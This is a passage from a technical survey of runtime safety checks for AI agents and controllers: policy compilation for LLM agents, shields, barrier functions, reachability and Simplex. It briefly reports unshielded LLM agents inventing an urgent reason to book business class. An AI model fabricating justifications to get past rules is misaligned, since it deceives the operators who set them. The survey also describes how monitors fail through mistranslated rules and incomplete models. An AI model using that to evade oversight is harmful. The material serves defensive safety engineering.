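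These checks find rules that can't work, but a rule can work and still have the wrong meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) checks for the two problems separately. Its compiler writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Deterministic tools look for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a judge model compares the meaning with the original text. In a replay of ordinary medical-records tasks, the resulting rules blocked at least 94% of the runs that tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the rulebook the rules covered but did not test whether the agent could still do its work, so the figure could reflect thorough enforcement or excessive blocking.

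In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, who may be a person or a model, approves conditions before a language model writes the policy. The reviewer sees one small condition at a time, in plain English next to its source sentence. The software uses the approved conditions to calculate a floor (requests the policy must allow) and a ceiling (the most it may allow). The language model then writes the policy, and a verifier either confirms that it lies between the floor and the ceiling or returns a request that the policy handles wrongly. On 200 cases, the result was equivalent to an independently compiled policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

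### When caching removes the cost

In *VIGIL*, the compilation call takes 4.05 s of the 4.38 s needed to guard a run. The other 0.33 s is spent converting the run's tool calls into a uniform list of events and testing the rules against it with a logic solver. The total stays stable as runs get longer because the model receives the run's vocabulary (its actions, argument names and values), which stops growing at about 10 kilobytes.

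If the operator can reuse the compiled rules, only the 0.33 s remains, a thirteenth of the original time. Reuse saves even more time when the software checks each call before the call runs. Suppose the booking assistant makes 20 calls and each check takes as long as a check of a full run. The 20 checks would take 88 s in total if the software compiled the rules each time, and 11 s if it compiled them once.

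Caching a compiled rule works if the rule depends only on things that stay the same. *VIGIL* proposes storing compiled rules for each skill, meaning a package of instructions and tools. However, its compiler may use only the vocabulary of the current run, and it reports a clause as unsupported if nothing in that run corresponds to the clause. Rules compiled from a run in which the agent never deleted a file may therefore lack the ban on deleting files. An operator who caches rules has to recompile them when a new kind of action appears, or compile them from the full list of tools from the start.

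Yu and colleagues take the second approach. Their compiler makes 40 model calls for each version of the airline rulebook, after which each decision takes about 3 microseconds and no model call. The rules take in facts about a particular customer only when they run, so the same rules work for every conversation until the rulebook or the tools change. For comparison, they built a judge model that reads the dialogue before each state-changing call. It needed 347 model calls in 250 conversations, or about 1.4 per conversation, so compiling uses less computation than judging after 29 conversations, if the calls are of similar size. The in-car system compiles its rules at the first turn of each conversation, so even a conversation with a single command requires a full compilation.

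Stored rules save little computation if a model still has to connect them to the agent's data. Yu and colleagues give the example of VeriGuard, which verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model at every check to map that data onto the code's arguments.

Compiling written rules into checkable conditions is rarely too expensive. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system, a GPT-5.5 agent translated 607 policies in 34 minutes at $0.028 each. The paper puts the cost of an engineer's work at roughly $11 per rule, so the savings leave money for people to review the results.

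### A sound check of the wrong rule

A sound checker guarantees only that the agent follows the translated rule, which may differ from what the operator meant. Where the translation is looser than the operator intended, the checker lets breaches through, and where it is stricter, the checker may block legitimate work. Making the checker faster or more rigorous doesn't correct the translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states that its monitor's guarantee assumes the policy faithfully represents what the user intends. Dantas and colleagues describe the danger as false assurance, which arises when a translation has valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

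Vatsa and colleagues illustrate how a rule can be mistranslated with a music app whose rules let band members download an album. One translation gives each user a role and tests whether the role is "band member", so a member of any band can download the album. Another tests whether the user belongs to the band that made it. Both are valid, and no later check can detect that the first is wrong. The booking assistant would have the same problem if the translation of its identity rule left out the ownership condition.

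Comparing compiled rules with a second set won't reveal a misreading that both sets share. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with a handwritten set, which also blocked all 228 of the calls that the compiled rules refused. But both sets blocked every flight update on a basic economy booking, although the airline allows a change of cabin. At least four refusals were wrong, and the researchers found them only by having a judge model review refused calls against the full policy and then examining the disagreements.

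A mistaken compiled rule also gives the same wrong answer every time the case comes up. In one *VIGIL* run, the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes omitted the word "bulk", and the monitor flagged the agent for rescheduling a single event. If the operator had cached the mistranslated rule, it would have blocked every such edit.

This regularity makes some mistakes easy to find in old records. A telecom rulebook required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check. When the researchers ran it on recorded conversations, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, and the software flagged the rule.

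Replay of this kind counts refusals, so it finds rules that are too strict. It does not find rules that are too loose or clauses that the compiler skipped, because neither produces a refusal. In the retail test, the compiled rules did not catch 40 violations, 21 of which involved refunds to the wrong payment method or exchanges of an item for itself. The rulebook forbids both, but the compiler had produced no rule for either.

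## Shields computed before the agent acts

Even correctly translated rules can leave an agent with no way to comply. For example, the booking assistant may have to cancel within three steps of the customer's confirmation when the supervisor who must approve the cancellation is away. To prevent this, the software has to find such dead ends in advance.

A shield is a component, computed from a model of the environment before the agent starts, that allows only actions from which the agent can keep obeying the rules. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea and tested it on hardware designs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. A shield is in effect the safety function φ(*s*, *a*) written out as a table, with an entry for each pair of state and action.

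### The safety game

The algorithm that builds a shield needs a safety rule and an abstraction. A safety rule, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", is one where every violation happens at a definite moment. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states that lists every state each action could lead to. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, and it needs no probabilities.

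The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks one of its possible outcomes. Real environments are rarely hostile, but a strategy that works against a hostile opponent works whatever happens. The steps are:

1. Combine the rule's automaton with the abstraction, so that each state records both the situation and what the rule still requires.
2. Put every state that breaks no rule into a set W.
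3. Delete each state in W that has no action keeping every possible successor inside W.
4. Repeat step 3 until a pass deletes nothing.
5. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

In symbols, each pass computes

W_{i+1} = {*s* ∈ W_i : some action *a* has Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ W_i}

where Post(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that *a* could lead to from *s*.

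Suppose, for example, that a robot is in a corridor of six squares with an open stairwell on square 6. It can move left, move right or stay where it is. Squares 4 and 5 are icy, and on ice any action may end with the robot sliding one square to the right.

| Pass | Squares in W | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | Every action could end on square 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Every action could end on square 5 |
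| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None | The robot can safely stay on each of them |

The finished shield allows all three actions on squares 1 and 2, but only "left" and "stay" on square 3. Checking only the next square would have let the robot step onto square 4, where it might slide into the stairwell whatever it did next.

The shield also blocks runs in which the robot steps onto the ice and happens to come back unharmed, so it is not transparent in Ray's sense. But Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield for the same abstraction could block less and still be safe. For every blocked action, some environment that fits the abstraction would make a violation possible no matter what the agent did afterwards.

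For the booking assistant, the opponent controls the supervisor. The algorithm deletes every state in which the customer has confirmed and the supervisor has not approved, because the approval might never come. The shield then blocks the request for confirmation until the supervisor has approved, which removes the conflict between the two rules.

Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, so the agent never gets stuck. If the algorithm deletes the starting state, no shield exists for that rule and model, and the developer finds this out before deployment.

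### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield uses action masking, so it needs an agent that can take a list of allowed actions as input. A post-shield uses action replacement. It works with any agent, including one that can't be retrained, but its designer has to decide what to execute in place of an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

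Replacing actions also complicates training, because the reward comes from an action the agent did not propose. The trainer can penalise the blocked proposal, which discourages the agent from repeating it. Or the trainer can assign the replacement's reward to the proposal. The agent may then keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely, which is harmless as long as the shield stays in place.

### The first measurements

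In one test, Alshiekh and colleagues used a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. In the resulting shield, the valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The algorithm derived this limit from the rules, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100.

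Building this shield took less than a second on a desktop computer. A shield for a robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 s. Shields for a 9 × 9 grid with bombs and for a simulated car took 2 s each.

In these tests the shields never made learning worse and often sped it up. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. On the grids, the ranking helped because the agent could learn about several actions from a single step. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced its two rules about surfacing without changing the score. These were small problems, though, and for the two grids the researchers had an exact model.

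### Paying in memory

Once the table exists, each check takes a single lookup. But the table has to cover every combination of values the model's variables can take, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

If a delivery robot's model has six variables, such as its two coordinates, heading, speed, battery charge and distance to the nearest person, with 20 levels each, it has 20^6 = 64 million states. At one bit for each of five actions, the table takes 40 MB, which a modern computer can easily store. A seventh variable raises this to 800 MB and an eighth to 16 GB. Doubling the number of levels for the original six variables multiplies the table's size by 2^6 = 64, to about 2.6 GB. The algorithm also has to work through all these states before the robot can move.

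The best remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. Bloem and colleagues expected shields to scale because a complex system tends to have only a few critical rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a taxi that earns a reward the first time it visits each pick-up point. A model of its rewards has to record which points it has visited, and 40 points have about a trillion combinations. The record doesn't affect whether the taxi hits another car, so the safety model can omit it. In the paper's experiments with *Pac-Man* and warehouse robots, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

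Compression also makes shields smaller. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, stores the shield as a decision tree and converts it into a more compact tree that allows the same actions. How much smaller the shield becomes depends on how regular the table is.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields described so far are absolute: they block any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. In a corridor where people could step in front of the robot at any moment, the algorithm may delete every state. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives a probability for each outcome of an action. The risk of an action is

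risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · p_min(*s*′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and p_min(*s*′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from *s*′ onwards.

Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed threshold, such as 5%. If no action in a state meets it, their shield allows the least risky ones. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1 and allow an action if δ · risk(*s*, *a*) is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, so the limit is 2% when the safest action carries a 1% risk and 40% when it carries 20%. If a state has a risk-free action, the shield allows only risk-free actions for any δ above zero. Because the table stores the risks themselves, an operator can change δ while the agent is running, but at four bytes per risk, the six-variable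 table would take 1.28 GB instead of 40 MB.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a run. An agent that takes 100 independent 1% risks has a 63% chance of at least one violation. For this reason, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) classifies simple threshold shields as unsafe and compares them with designs it classifies as safe. Threshold shields therefore suit soft constraints better than hard ones.

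Setting up such a shield used to require expertise in formal methods. *TEMPEST* (2021) computes shields for probabilistic environments, but its users had to extract the lookup table from its output and write their own code to connect it to a learning agent. Pranger and Könighofer's TEMPESTPY, a Python library built on it, reduces this to a few lines of code. They tried it in a grid world where, on certain tiles, the agent could slip into lava with probability 0.1. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent had only a few accidents during training. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent, only the shielded agent learned to avoid capture. The user still has to supply a model unless the environment comes from the companion library, which generates one. The software also lists every state individually, which restricts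 it to small state spaces.

### Computing only the next decision

Most of a shield's table describes states that the agent will never visit. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that computes only the part needed next, while the agent is still carrying out its last decision. For example, a robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. As it drives, the software builds a small model of what could happen up to the next junction and for a fixed number of steps beyond it, called the horizon, and calculates the risk of each way the robot could turn. If another robot commits to a route during this time, the software can update the result.

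The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, timing 200 calculations for each setting. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. With a horizon of 20, the average was under a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and the average exceeded 10 seconds near 30 steps. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues' offline shield took about six hours to compute for a similar map and a horizon of 10. The trained agent won about 96% of its games with online shielding, compared with 54% for an agent without a shield.

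Reducing the computation in this way weakens the safety guarantee. The shield does not check beyond its horizon, so the agent may enter a situation where every option is dangerous. The calculation time also has no upper bound, so the method works only if the agent can safely wait for a late result, which a robot at a junction can do but an aircraft usually cannot.

Agents trained behind a shield also tend to depend on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained *Snake* agents to take risks by cutting off their opponent. When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 games and the agent trained with one won 698. Penalties for blocked actions raised the second figure to at most 776. When tested with the shield, all versions won between 906 and 925. An operator who trains an agent this way should expect to keep running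 the shield's online computation for as long as the agent is in use.

### Rules that change during the run

A precomputed table is valid only while the rules stay the same. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one changes the rule about where it may drive. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the area the robot can see into a grid, which at its coarsest has 20 × 20 squares. Obstacles could cover any combination of squares, so preparing a shield for each combination would require 2^400 tables.

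Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 shields, one for each square that an obstacle could occupy, and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving. The software first keeps only the actions that all of these shields allow. This can leave a state with no action, for example if one shield allows only "left" and another only "right". The software therefore runs the deletion procedure again on what remains, which is faster than starting over because many unsafe transitions are already gone. To guard against obstacles that the robot can't see yet, the shield treats the edge of the visible area as a wall. The previous shield stays in force until the new one offers a safe action.

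The offline work took 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. The average time per online step ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. This is slow for the robot, which is modeled as making a new control decision every 0.1 s. The robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck, which a safety rule allows because it forbids harmful events but does not require progress.

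### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on how fast it is moving. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields that enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating these from a car's positions requires two consecutive positions for speed, three for acceleration and four for jerk. In general, a limit of order *k* requires *k* + 1 positions, and the time to build the shield can grow in proportion to |S|^(*k*+1) · |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions.

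A grid of 1,681 positions has about 8 trillion possible four-position sequences, but the algorithm can skip most of them because the car can move only a few squares at a time. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further in two ways. Their direct method stores only *k* positions, since the candidate next position supplies the last one. Their iterative method first solves for the speed limit, discards every history that breaks it, and then adds the limits on acceleration and jerk.

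| Grid and limits | Standard method | Direct | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,681 positions, up to jerk | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.9 s, 220 MB | 1.4 s, 219 MB |
| 56,991 positions, one order above jerk | Over 60 s | 48.1 s, 2,465 MB | 19.1 s, 956 MB |
| 441 positions, two orders above jerk | 46.5 s, 4,518 MB | 5.4 s, 607 MB | 6.5 s, 614 MB |

The iterative method saves the most computation when the limits on the lower orders eliminate many histories. They eliminated about 90% in the second case. In the third, they eliminated few until the last stage, so the extra passes took more computation than they saved. These shields also slow the agent down. In simulation, cars with limits only on the lower orders drove faster and finished sooner.

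### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee holds provided that the environment does only what the abstraction allows and the software identifies the current state correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for such a model of the environment as the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, because without some model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which state.

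Like any sound check, a shield blocks some useful actions if its model includes outcomes that never occur. Corsi and colleagues' grid does this because it treats a whole cell as blocked even if an obstacle covers only part of it. A finer grid blocks fewer useful actions but takes longer to compute.

If the abstraction omits an outcome that occurs, the guarantee fails. Suppose square 3 of the icy corridor is also slippery, but the model lists it as dry. The shield lets the robot stand there, and the robot slides onto the ice. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield allows every action. Such a departure proves that the model is wrong, so a careful developer would make it trigger an alarm and a fallback action.

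One response is to build uncertainty into the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses models that give each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. This protects against poor estimates, but not against outcomes missing from the model.

The main obstacle to shielding agents with open-ended tools is that the shield's model can omit possible outcomes. A coding agent with command-line access can run any program, and the result depends on files, networks and other programs that no finite model describes in full. A sound abstraction would have to include almost every state, even forbidden ones, as a possible result of a command, so the shield would block nearly every command. A narrower abstraction would let the agent work, but the guarantee would not cover the outcomes that the abstraction omits.

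Shields are more practical if the agent has a fixed set of tools and the rules mostly concern the order of calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds one for LLM agents that follow written manuals. In its travel-booking example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may choose business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. The software translates the manual into temporal formulas and turns these into a game in which the opponent picks the result of each tool call. It builds the shield once per manual and reuses it for every task. A separate solver checks arguments such as the travel class.

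The shield also marks calls that bring the agent closer to finishing, and it blocks the agent from ending the task while the booking is still missing. This addresses agents that stay safe by making no progress on the task. Across eight domains, small open models with the shield followed their manuals better than unshielded proprietary models did.

The game covers the sequence of calls and their reported results, both of which it takes from language models. One set of models translates the manual and tests the translation on sample runs. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not prove the translation captures every requirement. Another model reads the task and the tool outputs during the run and labels them in the game's terms. Unshielded agents in the study often invented an urgent reason to book business class. If the labelling model labels a weak excuse as urgent, the shield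 will look up the wrong state and approve the ticket.

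## Correcting control actions within a deadline

A shield's table works when the agent picks from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "stay". A steering angle or a motor voltage can take any value in a range, and so can the positions and speeds that determine whether a command is safe. Robots, vehicles and aircraft therefore usually check each command at run time. In every control cycle, the software reads the sensors, the controller proposes a command, and a safety filter either passes it or changes it to a safe one. The motors or brakes then hold that command until the next cycle.

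The cycle's length, called the control period, sets the filter's deadline. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds and for a car's steering, which needs one every 50 milliseconds. The booking assistant can wait for a slow check because the reservation doesn't change in the meantime. If a car's filter is late, the car keeps following the old command, and at 20 metres per second it travels a metre in 50 milliseconds.

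### Replacement, projection and masking

The three ways of altering an agent's choice that Krasowski and colleagues distinguish need different amounts of computation when actions are continuous.

In action replacement, a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes, can replace an unsafe action with its own, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many actions exist. The software can also pick a verified action at random, but then it has to compute the set of verified actions.

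Action projection solves an optimisation problem in which *a* is the proposed action and *â* the substitute:

minimise dist(*a*, *â*) subject to φ(*s*, *â*) = 1

If the constraints are linear in the action and distance is Euclidean, finding the closest action that satisfies them is a quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time.

Action masking takes one test per action if the list of actions is finite. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the agent's full range down to the safe range. If the steering can turn 30 degrees either way but the software has verified only turns of up to 10 degrees as safe, a command of 15 degrees becomes 5, and a command of 6 degrees becomes 2 even though 6 was already safe. The method also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so the software may have to discard some safe actions to fit this shape.

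Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a quadrotor drone that moved in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five common algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO), using ten random seeds for each. All three methods relied on the same precomputed set of safe states, so the online check only had to confirm that every possible next state lay inside it.

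No agent with a check in place broke a constraint. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest corrections. With SAC, for example, the trained agent needed a correction in 5% of steps under replacement and 52% under projection. A projected action lies on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions in the next step and leads to another correction. Small numerical errors also left some projection problems without a solution, so projection needs a fallback action.

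The ranking does not always hold. Masking did best with TD3. Both tasks only required keeping a machine steady, and replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one would probably work less well for a robot carrying a full cup. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projection if the engineer already has one of the two formulations described next. Their study compares how computation grows but gives no running times, so it doesn't show which method fits a given deadline.

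### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*(*x*), measures the safety margin of a machine in state *x*. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the machine may use it up. If the condition always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least *h*(0)·e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero.

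To test a command *u*, the filter needs to know how *u* affects the margin. Many machines follow the equation d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the state changes by itself and *g* how strongly the command acts on it. The chain rule then gives

d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u*

where ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*. Once the sensors have supplied *x*, everything here except *u* is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in *u*. The filter picks the nearest command that satisfies it:

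minimise ‖*u* − *u*_nom‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where *u*_nom is the proposed command. This is a quadratic program with one unknown per motor or other input, and each further safety rule adds one inequality.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at distance *x*, and its command *u* is its approach speed. Then d*x*/d*t* = −*u*, and the distance itself can serve as the margin, *h*(*x*) = *x*. The condition becomes −*u* ≥ −α*x*, or

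*u* ≤ α*x*

With *x* = 4 m and α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 2 m/s. The filter reduces a requested speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged. At 1 m from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s.

The choice of α also determines how late a check can be. If the robot is driving at its limit and the next command never arrives, it reaches the wall after *x*/(α*x*) = 1/α seconds, which is 2 s for α = 0.5. Raising α to 2 lets the robot drive faster near the wall but leaves it only 0.5 s.

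Other machines have less time to spare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically cover sampled or delayed commands. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) describes one remedy, an extra margin proportional to the time between samples. For a robot that moves at up to 3 m/s and checks every 0.1 s, the margin is 0.3 m, and checking half as often doubles it.

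The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. In practice, a motor command usually sets a force, which changes the speed only gradually. The command then does not appear in d*h*/d*t*, so the engineer has to add a condition on how fast that rate changes. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) does this for robot arms. Its filter enforces 168 safety conditions at once and runs more than 1,000 times per second. With so many conditions, there may be no command that meets them all. The filter can then allow violations at a high penalty, which usually keeps the arm safe but turns hard constraints into soft ones.

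Finding a valid *h* is often harder than solving the program. For *h* to be valid, the machine must have an available command that satisfies the condition in every safe state. The distance to the wall is not a valid *h* for a heavy robot with weak brakes, because the robot may be unable to stop in time while still some metres away.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for a formula by planning a path to a safe state in every cycle. It looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine within all limits and brings it to a terminal set, with the first command as close as possible to the proposed one. A terminal set is a set of states where a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely, such as standing still in an empty area. The machine executes the first command, and the filter plans again from the new state.

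If the solver finds no solution, the machine carries out the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set, until the solver succeeds again. It can do the same when a solution arrives late. This works as long as the model predicts the machine's motion accurately. If outside disturbances can push the machine off course, the filter has to plan within tighter limits.

Longer plans have more unknowns to solve for. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tests a predictive filter that adjusts the foot placement of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Extending the horizon from six to eight planning steps doubled the optimisation time from about 200 ms to about 400 ms per cycle, but the filter intervened less aggressively because it planned further ahead. The optimiser ran on an external PC connected by cable. A separate low-level controller kept the robot stable between updates, since a walking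 robot could hardly wait 400 ms for each command.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes in advance, for every state, whether the machine can still avoid failure. The result is the backward reachable tube, which contains all states from which the worst possible disturbance can force the machine into failure within a set time, whatever the controller does. A safety filter lets any command through while the machine is outside the tube, and at the tube's edge it applies the command that best keeps the machine out.

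The calculation resembles the game behind a shield, with the disturbance as the opponent. The software covers the state space with a grid and gives each point a starting value, *V*₀, equal to its distance from the failure region (negative inside it). In simplified form, it then repeats the update

*V*_{k+1}(*x*) = min{ *V*_k(*x*), max_u min_d *V*_k(*x*′) }

where *x*′ is the state that follows *x* a moment later under command *u* and disturbance *d*. The points whose final value is zero or less form the tube.

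A grid with *N* points per axis and *n* state variables has *N*^*n* points. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles up to four variables. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a four-variable pursuit problem takes 16 ms with 31 points per axis and 222 ms with 51. The finer grid has about seven times as many points and requires smaller time steps, so the calculation takes almost 14 times as long.

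The quadrotor in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark has six state variables. A grid with 31 points per axis would have 888 million points and take up 3.6 GB at four bytes per point. Even if each point took no longer to compute than in the four-variable problem, the calculation would take about 16 s.

For this reason, engineers have usually computed the tube offline, which typically takes minutes to hours, and looked up values while the machine runs. The lookup is fast, but its guarantee no longer holds if the wind, the obstacles or the machine's own dynamics differ from those assumed in the calculation. Weekly and Bayen's solver can recompute the tube in every control cycle for small problems, so the filter can use current conditions. They expect larger problems to need other methods, such as splitting the system into parts or training a neural network to approximate *V*, which is harder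 to certify.

Another alternative, set-based reachability, uses simple shapes that are guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach from the current one. Krasowski and colleagues note that, for most shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Like other sound checks, set-based reachability also rejects some safe commands.

### The Simplex architecture

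Simplex, the best-known form of runtime assurance, replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. It also suits learned controllers, because engineers only have to verify the safe controller and the monitor.

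The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed *v*, its backup controller brakes at a constant rate *b*, and the check and the switch together take *t* seconds. The robot then needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Braking from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 1 m. A delay of 0.1 s before braking raises the total stopping distance to 1.2 m, and a delay of 0.5 s raises it to 2 m. The slower monitor therefore always has to take over from the main controller earlier, even in cycles when it finishes quickly.

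To decide when to switch, the monitor needs a region from which the backup is sure to recover. Computing this region during operation uses current conditions but burdens a small onboard computer. A region computed at design time takes little computation to check but is conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two by measuring offline how well each backup recovers, then building the region from those measurements at run time. In a test that limited the vehicle's sideways deviation to 1 m, the main controller needed about one brief intervention per run.

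The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back once the system is safe and stable. Switching back too early may make the machine alternate rapidly between the controllers, while waiting too long keeps it on the slower backup longer than necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, which reduces unnecessary switches by letting the backup pass limited information to the main controller.

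### Solve times and control periods

Several of these methods now run well within the control periods of real machines when the problem is small. For the reachability problems below, the periods correspond to 100 and 30 updates per second, which are common targets that Weekly and Bayen use.

| Method | Problem and processor | Time per solve | Control period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, program solved offline | Motor drive, dSPACE1007 | 28 µs at worst | 150 µs | Wabersich and colleagues |
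| Barrier function built from an 80-step plan | Simulated car steering | 5.95 ms | 50 ms | Wabersich and colleagues |
| Reachability, 3 variables, 51 points per axis | Pursuit problem, RTX 4000 Ada | 8.9 ms | 10 ms | Weekly and Bayen |
| Reachability, 3 variables, 41 points per axis | Pursuit problem, Jetson AGX Thor | 15 ms | 33 ms | Weekly and Bayen |
| Reachability, 4 variables, 51 points per axis | Pursuit problem, RTX 4000 Ada | 222 ms | 33 ms | Weekly and Bayen |

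The table has no row for Simplex because its monitor's running time depends on the test it uses, which may be any of those in the table or a simple lookup.

A filter that meets its deadline on average can still miss it when the machine is in danger. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), which speeds up filters whose barrier function is a neural network, notes that times measured on one processor are not evidence of a worst case. Establishing the worst case requires analyzing the program on the hardware that will run it. Wabersich and colleagues found the worst case for the motor by solving the quadratic program offline for all states. The solution consists of 127 regions with a simple formula in each, so the slowest possible check searches all 127.

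General-purpose solvers repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that this does not directly bound the number of steps. When such a solver stops without an answer, the engineer also can't tell whether the solver failed or no safe command exists. For filters with one safety condition and separate limits on each input, the paper's exact algorithm needs to examine at most 2*n* breakpoints for *n* inputs, or eight for a drone with four motor commands.

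Aircraft makers have another reason to avoid online solvers, because they would have to certify the solver for every possible flight situation. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a direct formula for the solution, which applies once the software knows which constraints are active, meaning that they limit the command at that moment. With *p* constraints there are up to 2^*p* combinations, but the active ones rarely change from one cycle to the next. The filter therefore tests whether the last combination still applies and searches for a new one only if it doesn't. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, it had to search in only 8 of 3,000 cycles.

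A filter can also save computation by solving the program only when the margin is running low. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) reduced the number of solves from 2,401 to 142 in a spacecraft experiment. The filter starts each solve early enough to finish before the margin runs out. This requires a known upper limit on computation time, and a solve that exceeded that limit would void the guarantee.

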